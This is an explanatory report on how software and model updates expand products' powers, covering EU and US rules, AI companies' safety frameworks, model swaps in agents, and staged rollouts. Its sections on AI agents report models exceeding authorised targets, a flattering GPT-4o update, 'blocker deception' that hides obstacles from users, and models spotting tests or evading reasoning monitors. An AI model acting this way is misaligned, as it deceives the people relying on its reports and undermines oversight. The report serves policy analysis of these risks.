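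New functions often increase that risk because they give attackers more ways in. The preamble therefore treats them more strictly than security fixes or minor additions such as another menu language. A maker can't avoid the test by bundling a new function with a security fix.

The Commission brought foresight back into the test when it explained how to apply it. According to Schnurr, its draft guidance treated an update as substantial, not routine, if it brought new or increased risks that the original assessment had not anticipated. The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts, according to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, so a court could still hold a maker to the stricter wording of the definition.

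The European Commission's documents also differ on what happens to older devices. In their FAQs, the Commission's staff imagine a smart television that goes on sale in mid-2027, before the Act applies. In 2029 its maker sends an update that lets it control smart-home systems. They treat the update as a substantial modification and conclude that the maker must bring the television into compliance. But according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the final guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a maker that substantially modifies a product that went on sale before the Act applied doesn't have to bring the entire product into compliance.

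The guidance is newer and the Commission formally adopted it, so makers will probably follow it. The guidance makes adding functions to old devices cheaper, but an attacker could then reach a well-tested new function through an old part of the software that nobody has reassessed.

The stove update would probably be a substantial modification under this Act, because someone who hacked the robot could now start a fire. But the new assessment would cover only whether a hacker could make the robot light the stove, not whether the robot might fail to turn it off.

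The Act covers changes to the maker's own servers better than UN Regulation 156, the rule for vehicle updates. It counts remote data processing as part of the product if the maker is responsible for designing the software and the product needs the processing for one of its functions. If the robot's cooking software ran on the maker's servers, a change there could still count as a modification of the robot. An AI model that the maker rents from another company may fall outside this definition.

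### How American medical-device rules approve changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. After the FDA clears a device, the maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. This process is slow for AI software, which a maker may want to retrain several times a year.

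In December 2022 Congress gave makers another route by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance recommends three parts:

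- A description of each planned change, specific enough for the maker to test it.
- A protocol for making the changes. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results each change must achieve, and how the maker will release the update and tell users about it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

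The maker of software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of cases in a set of images not used to develop it. The maker can immediately release a version that finds 92%, but not one that finds 88%, even if that version is better in other ways. To lower the threshold to 88%, the maker generally has to go back to the FDA, because changing the plan requires a new review.

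Two further rules stop changes from accumulating unnoticed. The FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use. And a maker that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one later modified under the plan, so one series of small changes can't become the starting point for the next.

An ordinary household robot is not a medical device, and no American agency would have to approve it or its stove update in advance. But if the maker sold the robot as an aid for people with paralysis, and the FDA cleared it to carry objects, the maker would need a new clearance for the stove update unless an authorised plan covered it, because the update could significantly affect safety. A plan would be unlikely to cover it, because unattended cooking is hard to describe as a form of carrying. A plan could more easily have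 covered the update if the FDA had cleared the robot to "help with household tasks", but the agency could then have asked for evidence about those tasks from the start.

The maker and the regulator agree on the plan. The user has no part in approving it, although the FDA can require the maker to update the labelling as the device changes. A family could therefore wake up to find that their robot can now cook, a change the FDA properly authorised years earlier, when somebody else owned the robot.

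Outsiders can't easily judge how good the authorised plans are, because the FDA publishes only summaries of them. It would help to know how often makers have held back an update because it failed its tests. If this never happens, the tests may be too easy.

A plan can also miss effects outside the device. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital system that estimates patients' risk before surgery. Its maker retrains it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But two systems from other companies use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide when to alert the ward. Both may now perform worse because their makers validated them with the old scores. Similarly, the robot's stove function might depend on a smoke alarm that another company makes and can update.

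### Who pays when an update causes harm

If the robot starts a fire, the people it harms may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software as well as physical goods. Liability is strict, so claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts may presume some of this in certain circumstances.

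The directive it replaces dates from 1985 and still covers older products, including almost everything now in people's homes. Under the 1985 rules, a maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. A maker could plausibly use this defence if an update introduced the fault two years later. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the maker's control. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of a product's ability to learn or gain new functions after its sale.

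The maker may also be liable for failing to send an update. According to the European Commission, the directive doesn't itself require updates, but makers remain liable for defects caused by a missing update. For example, if the maker learns that its robot sometimes leaves a burner on and doesn't correct the fault while it can still send updates, it may have to pay for a resulting fire, even though the fault was unknown when the robot was sold.

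Responsibility can also fall on others:

- The supplier of a defective AI model may be liable alongside the maker that built the model into its robot.
- A company that substantially modifies the robot outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, takes on a maker's liability.
- An owner who refuses a safety update may be left without compensation, since the preamble says that makers should not be liable for a missing update that they supplied and the owner did not install.

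As with Britain's insurance rule for cars, the last of these is harsh when the maker bundles a repair with a new function, because someone who refuses to let the robot cook may lose a claim over a fault in its wheels. A court might decide that the maker never supplied the repair if owners could get it only with the stove function, but the directive doesn't settle this.

Neighbours can claim too, because the directive protects people who suffer damage whether or not they bought the product. Few other rules on updates help bystanders at all. But the directive only helps them after the damage is done, and strict liability does little to restrain a maker that expects to be out of business before the claims arrive.

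In the United States, state law mostly governs compensation, so the answer varies by state. An FDA authorisation allows the maker to release a change, but doesn't by itself determine who pays if the change injures somebody.

### How much should foresight excuse?

The table shows how far the treatment of the stove update depends on whether the maker foresaw it.

| Rules | Apply from | Does foresight excuse the change? | The stove update |
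|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes | New assessment if unforeseen and if it requires new protective devices |
| AI Act | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | Yes | A new purpose, but Article 43(4) probably doesn't apply to the robot |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Not in the definition; partly in the preamble | Probably a new cybersecurity assessment |
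| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Not from liability for a defect | The maker pays if a defect causes the fire |
| US medical-device rules | Plans possible since December 2022 | Only if the FDA authorised that change in a plan | New clearance unless a plan covers it |

Foresight has an obvious weakness as an excuse, because the maker decides what to write down. It could state in its first assessment that the robot "may take on further household tasks as its software improves". In the everyday sense, it would then have foreseen the robot using the stove, since cooking is a household task. If that were enough, one sentence could excuse almost any update, and the makers with the vaguest plans would have the most freedom. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

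Supporters of advance planning can reply that a change counts as foreseen only if the maker has worked out what it involves. The AI Act supports this reading for systems that keep learning after sale. The provider must determine the changes in advance, keep them within the limits of the risk assessment, and describe them in the technical documentation, along with the means of keeping the system compliant. The FDA goes further by requiring a test for each change and a result it must achieve. A maker can't write a meaningful test for "further household tasks", so it has to name a specific task, such as using the stove, which the regulator can then object to.

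This is a good reply where an outsider reads the plan. It is much weaker for the many EU products that makers assess themselves, because an authority may see the documents only after something has gone wrong. The maker would then have a strong incentive to interpret those documents in its own favor when arguing about what it had foreseen.

Rare disasters are also hard to test for, as they were with Full Self-Driving. A robot that cooked 500 meals in a laboratory without a fire could still start about two fires a year if it cooked every day. To show with 95% confidence that it starts fewer than one fire per million meals, the maker would need about three million meals without a fire. That would take 10,000 robots ten months at one meal a day.

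A plan could let the maker collect this evidence in stages, with the robots cooking only while somebody is in the kitchen until they have prepared enough meals. But the supervision would improve the record, as with Tesla's checks on drivers, so the maker would have to count a failure whenever a person turned off a burner that the robot had left on by mistake.

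## How do AI companies release stronger models into products already in use?

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, tools (such as a web browser or an email account) and permission to use them. The company behind the agent can replace the model without changing the rest. The app then looks the same and the owner's old permissions still apply, but a more capable model is using them.

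### What a better model does with the same permissions

Small gains in reliability can greatly increase how much an agent does alone. Suppose booking a family holiday takes 20 steps, and the agent asks its owner for help whenever a step fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent finishes the booking without help in about 36% of cases. At 99%, it does so in about 82% of cases, and the owner can no longer count on the agent getting stuck as a safeguard.

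A new model can also be more or less likely than its predecessor to exceed its permissions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorized to work on. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, never did.

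On this evidence, a customer who moved to Astra got a more capable and better behaved agent. But OpenAI designed the test to look for this particular failure, after an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, another AI company. A new model could do worse on something nobody has thought to test. OpenAI also acknowledges that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which limits what good results can show.

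### Who chooses the version

Software developers who build products on another company's model can often choose between a pinned version and a moving name. In 2024, a developer could ask OpenAI for "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and keep getting that exact model, or ask for "gpt-4o" and get whichever version OpenAI chose at the time. Google offers similar moving names that end in "latest". In its developer documentation, it has promised to email developers two weeks before it changes the model behind one of these names, but the developers may not tell the people who use their products.

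A developer can keep a product pinned to an old model only as long as the AI company keeps that model running. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is probably enough time for the developer of a writing app, but it is tight for a company that has to retest a household robot with a new model in control. The robot company may be tempted to test less.

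People who use a company's own app have less choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it introduced a router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower, more thorough one should answer each message. OpenAI also removed older models from the menu, but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because many people complained. A router makes it hard to tell when an assistant has changed, since two messages in the same conversation may go to different models.

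Coding agents can change through updates to their software or to the model they use. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's own computer. By default it downloads new versions in the background and switches to them the next time it starts. It also accepts short model names such as "opus", which select a recent model in that family unless the user asks for a specific one. A programmer may therefore get new tools from a software update and a new model from a server-side change in the same week. Users have more control over software updates than they do with most household devices, because they can turn automatic updates off or choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind and skips versions with serious faults.

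### How GPT-4 changed in three months

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered as pinned versions. When they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

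Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that usually guessed "prime" would score high and one that usually guessed "not prime" would score low, even if neither had worked out the answers. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code. These marks stopped the code from running directly, but the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

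Chen and his colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, about what a model would score if it nearly always answered "not prime". This supports the critics' account of the June version but doesn't fully support their account of the March version, because guessing alone wouldn't produce 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

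The distinction between behaviour and capability matters a lot for judging whether OpenAI's models are getting worse, but less to somebody who depends on the product. A program that fed GPT-4's code straight into another system would have broken in June, even though the model could still write good code.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The model became noticeably sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

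In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. This weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

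A small trial is usually a good way to catch a bad update, but this one measured whether people liked the model, and they did. Flattery is also harder to notice in one conversation than across thousands.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Its recent practice is better in at least one respect. When it updated two smaller models on 7 October 2026, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and deceive users. Later that month it published a similar report for a minor version, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the company releases the model.

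### When an update needs a new safety assessment

The largest AI companies have each written a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The frameworks focus on catastrophes, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant new features if they make the earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". A new tool can therefore require a new assessment even if the model stays the same. An incremental update counts if it increases the model's capability by an unexpectedly large amount.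 This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to test an update at least a little to find out whether the increase is that large. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders decides unclear cases.

The GPT-4o update came ten days after OpenAI published this framework and fell outside its scope. The update made the model more agreeable but no better at biology, hacking or AI research, the three areas OpenAI tracks.

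Google fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats later versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Google screens various versions as it finishes further rounds of training, using measures such as size and general benchmark scores. A version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than the last one it released, so a long series of small improvements should eventually add up to a material increase. UN Regulation 156 guards against gradual change in cars in much the same way.

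Anthropic used to have the most precise rule for when to retest its models. It promised in 2023 to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A critic's article, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes this original version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic later extended the three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still had the six-month rule, which counted better prompting and better software around the model. Both can make an agent more capable without changing the model.

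Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy no longer defines "significantly" with a number. The regular reports limit the damage from a misjudgement, since the model should still appear in one within about half a year, but that is a long time if an agent using the model has access to somebody's bank account.

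| Company | Does a minor version count? | Does a new tool count? | What does the company promise to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If it is significantly more capable; otherwise it waits for the next Risk Report | Not as a separate trigger | Risk Reports, with some redactions, and analyses of much stronger models |
| OpenAI | If its capability rises unexpectedly far | Yes, if it makes the earlier reports inapplicable | Test results and its reasoning for major releases |
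| Google | It may get a quick screening; a full assessment only if the increase could undermine the safety case | Not as a separate trigger | No fixed promise to the public; it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

The companies often publish more than they promise, as OpenAI did with its minor versions in October. But all three frameworks share a weakness, which is that the company decides whether an update is large enough to matter. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision but criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

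### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The February revision also changed what Anthropic will do if it finds a danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

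Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances. For example, it promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it both has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

The argument about competitors has some merit when the danger is misuse, because withholding Anthropic's model does less good if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's. OpenAI and Google make similar allowances for what rival models can already do. But the argument doesn't work for accidents in products that people already use. If an update makes the agent on somebody's laptop more likely to delete files, that person's files are at greater risk even if a competitor's agent would delete them too, because the competitor's agent isn't installed there.

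### Staged releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

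Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes how the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. This is routing again, but here it reduces what the product can do in areas where Anthropic considers the stronger model too dangerous.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). For nearly three weeks, any product built on those models had to switch to a different one or stop working. Discussions of staged release usually concern who gets a model first, but customers also need to know what their agents will do if a model is withdrawn.

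OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the same article. During the preview, OpenAI continued to test the models and work with partners before releasing them widely. It rated all three models in the family High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, one level below the top of its scale.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, might have a Critical level of hacking ability, the top level in its framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development of models at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's newest models, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and stricter isolation of the computers on which it tests those models. OpenAI also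 said it would revise the framework.

OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September, less than four weeks after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger protections against harmful hacking. The company slowed down, which set back its research considerably. However, outsiders have little basis for judging whether four weeks was enough, because OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had been met.

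OpenAI's new protections include automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in products outside the company. This could also help ordinary customers, because it might detect an agent that starts doing things its owner never asked for. But monitoring is less reliable if the model's reasoning is hard to follow, and OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

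On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It added both to ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex, and the service through which other companies use its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the system card rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and rates Astra High for its ability to speed up AI research.

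The changes in behaviour were mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this fault "blocker deception" and has a section on it in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes further findings from the card that the new Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

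Of these findings, the model's failure to mention obstacles probably matters most to people who already use an agent, because they supervise it largely through what it reports. If last month's model reported that it couldn't find the invoices and this month's writes a summary without them, the user may pay the wrong bill and never know why. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the problem. A company that uses the same model in its own product presumably has to learn that it needs similar instructions and then write them itself.

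### What outsiders require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A company that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, must publish a report on it no later than the release. Large companies must include a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also explain publicly how they decide when a modification is substantial. Because the law leaves that decision to them, it has the same weakness as the frameworks, which is that a company can set a high threshold.

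On 28 May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The framework mentions lighter tests at moments such as the release of an updated model, but gives no measure of how large a modification must be before California's duty applies.

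OpenAI's European promises are more specific. It will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk. The last example could cover giving an old model a new tool. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

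OpenAI won't consider a six-monthly update to a model's report necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception could often apply, because OpenAI released new or updated models on four dates between 3 September and 17 November 2026. The more capable model would need its own report, which limits the harm, but customers who stayed on the older model, perhaps because they had pinned it, would be relying on an old report.

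The US government has no general power to license AI models, but since June 2026 it has had a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced ones up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's experience that month suggests that refusing to cooperate could hurt a company. The testing happens early enough to stop a dangerous release, which California's reports and most European updates cannot do. But the framework is also the least open of the three, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how it works.

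### Who is protected when an agent changes?

These checks mostly protect the public from catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law and OpenAI's document for regulators use a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a new model made a shopping agent waste $500 for each of a million customers, the $500 million loss would be below all of these thresholds, even if a court treated the purchases as one incident.

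Treating catastrophic risks separately is sensible, because a company that had to investigate every wasted purchase as carefully as a biological weapon would do both badly. Some of this work also benefits an agent's owner. A model that resists hijacking by criminals is safer for its owner, and OpenAI's published tests of whether models obey restrictions are directly relevant to anyone who has set restrictions.

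But an owner would have to find those tests and know which model the agent uses. Many people who own an AI device aren't customers of the company that made the model. Alexa+, for instance, runs partly on Anthropic's models, and someone who asks an Echo speaker to book a plumber has no obvious reason to read Anthropic's Risk Reports. The company that sells the device could more easily tell its customers, but the three frameworks don't apply to it, and California's law and the European code deal mainly with model developers.

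None of these frameworks or outside checks requires anyone to tell the owner of an installed agent that its model has changed, ask for fresh consent, or keep the old model available. A developer with a pinned version and 60 days' notice can at least test the new model and tighten the agent's permissions before the switch. The person whose email and bank card the agent uses normally has no pinned version and gets no advance notice.

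## Which safeguards catch a harmful expansion, and which do not?

The law often lets the maker decide whether an update is large enough to matter, so owners depend heavily on the safeguards makers build into their releases. A maker can send an update to a few devices first, ask owners for consent again when a device gains powers, require a signature before the device's authority grows, or let owners refuse or undo a change. Each safeguard works well against some failures but does almost nothing against others.

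### Releasing to a few devices first

In a staged release, companies typically choose each group of devices at random, according to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023). Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule, while Google Play's is more flexible.

Engineers often call the first stage a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes it as a controlled experiment in which some users get the new version, others keep the current one, and developers block the new version if it performs significantly worse. Comparing the groups helps developers tell whether a rise in hard braking came from the new software or from a week of ice, because ice would affect both groups.

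The maker also needs a stopping rule that sets out in advance which results will end the release. The release of a driving function might stop if updated cars brake for no reason twice as often as cars without the update, or if even one updated car drives through a red light. An engineer who checks an ordinary statistical test every hour will probably see a false alarm eventually, because each check is another chance for a fluke. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method from Netflix that allows continuous checking while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm fixed, so a program can halt a bad release without anyone watching it.

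If the release fails, the maker rolls the cohort back to the old version. Tesla did much of this in October 2021, after it sent a faulty version of FSD Beta to 11,728 cars in its early-access programme late on a Saturday. After a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its chips could lose contact, and the car might brake for no reason. Drivers began to complain the next morning, and within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. It returned other cars to earlier software or switched off their collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. On Monday it began sending a corrected version.

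NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) records 39 customer reports and no known crashes. Staged release is best at catching faults like this one, which was frequent and which drivers noticed at once. However, the response left some cars without emergency braking for about a day.

### Two rollouts that failed

CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted organisations around the world in 2024, makes Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. At the time, the company released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the release of the configuration files that set what Falcon looked for.

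According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file made Falcon check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch had never caused trouble. Their success had added to CrowdStrike's confidence in its checks. This time Falcon tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

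CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* lists an IT system used by more than half of Britain's GP practices among those affected. Withdrawing the file didn't revive computers that had already crashed, and it took until about 29 July to get 99% of them back online.

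A trial on a few hundred computers would almost certainly have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that these files needed staged release too. The company now sends them to successively larger groups, with time to collect data between steps, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. A device maker would leave the same gap if it staged its software updates but turned on a feature flag or replaced a server-side model for everyone at once.

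Jeep's failure a year later was partly one of communication. A stopping rule is of little use if complaints don't quickly reach somebody who can apply it. On 10 October 2025 the company sent an infotainment update to its plug-in hybrid Wranglers, and some then lost power, which could happen while driving. WardsAuto reports that a Jeep representative told owners on an online forum the next day not to install it. But the maker's safety office opened an investigation only on 14 October, the day NHTSA called to say it had more than 200 complaints. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles and lists no known accidents or injuries.

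Like CrowdStrike's, Jeep's update added no new powers, but an update that adds a driving function depends on the same kind of release process.

### What two quiet weeks can show

Suppose a carmaker with a million cars on the road sends a new driving function to 1% of them. These 10,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day with the function on, so they cover 4.2 million miles in 14 days. Nothing serious happens, and the carmaker has to decide whether to send the function to the rest.

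If the function caused one serious event every 1.4 million miles on average, you would expect three events over the trial's 4.2 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A trial with no serious events therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than one per 1.4 million miles. The full fleet would drive 30 million miles a day, so at that rate it could have about 21 serious events a day.

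This shortcut is called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because e⁻³ is close to 0.05. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The result is an upper limit rather than a forecast, so the function in the example may be safe, but two weeks without a serious event can't distinguish a safe function from one that would cause 20 a day.

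The maker would need 90 million miles without an event to rule out more than one a day in the full fleet, and the original cohort would take 300 days to drive that far. Widening the release in steps would be faster. Two more weeks with 10% of the fleet would add 42 million miles and, if no event occurred, lower the upper limit for the full fleet from 21 events a day to about two. If the true rate were one event per 1.4 million miles, this larger cohort would have about two a day, so the maker would discover the problem quickly.

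*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions a formal version of this idea called confidence bootstrapping. The maker uses safe driving so far to support a prediction about a limited period ahead, and widens the release only as the predictions improve.

Even this approach works poorly for the rarest harms. If ordinary driving led to one fatal crash every 125 million miles, the maker would need 375 million miles without a fatal crash to show that the function was no worse. The 1% cohort would take almost three and a half years to drive that far. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore calls it impractical to show safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone.

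### Why a clean trial can mislead

The arithmetic also holds only if the trial resembles the full release, which it may not when the participants are volunteers. In October 2021 Elon Musk announced that the new FSD Beta would go to drivers with high safety scores, according to Popular Science. This was a sensible way to protect the public but, as with Tesla's own test drivers in Europe, it probably made the results look better than those of a full release.

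Heavy users can also make the results of a short trial differ from what happens after full release, as *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically. In a car, drivers who use the function every day would supply most of the early data, while someone who turns it on twice a year and has forgotten how it works might hardly appear.

Choosing the cohort at random would reduce these biases, but it conflicts with letting owners decide whether they want the function. A maker can get most of both benefits by offering the function to a random group, letting each owner accept or decline, and comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

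Other dangers occur only in particular conditions. If 1% of the trial's miles were in snow, the cohort drove 42,000 snowy miles, and by the rule of three, serious events could still happen as often as once every 14,000 of them. A trial in July would include almost no snowy miles.

Overreliance is harder to catch because it grows slowly. Suppose drivers watch the road closely for two months and then begin to look away. A 14-day trial would end before that change, however many cars took part. To detect it, the maker would have to keep a comparison group without the function for perhaps a year, and measure how often drivers look away instead of waiting for crashes.

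*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a result of zero. Driving trial records may be too crude for this check. Salako and Muhammad consider software that monitors a self-driving car and decides when to intervene. If a log shows only that the software failed four times in 50,000 decisions, the software may have braked four times without cause or missed four real dangers. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Successful interventions are also ambiguous, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake.

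After an update, it is also unclear how much of the old version's record still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a related example, in which an automated car moves to somewhat easier conditions. With 200 test scenarios in the new conditions and no failures, confidence in the car's safety was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raised it only to 89.9%, and further scenarios from those conditions would have added very little. A company that retrains its driving model every few weeks should probably expect similarly limited support from tests of earlier versions.

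Staged release is still the best protection against frequent faults, despite these problems. But a maker should write down beforehand what would make a clean result unconvincing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include such doubts, which they call defeaters, in their templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. One defeater would be "The testers were unusually careful", and the maker would have to answer it before widening the release.

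### Asking again when powers grow

Google's Chrome browser requires fresh consent for some updates to extensions, the small programs users can add to it. Each extension declares the permissions it needs, such as access to browsing history. If an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*.

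The privacy company IronVest ran into this rule when it added functions to its extension. One of them uses AI to check downloaded files for threats and needs permission to detect downloads. In *Why did Chrome disable the extension?*, IronVest explains to customers why the extension has stopped working and what each new permission does. Few owners of speakers or cars get such a specific explanation.

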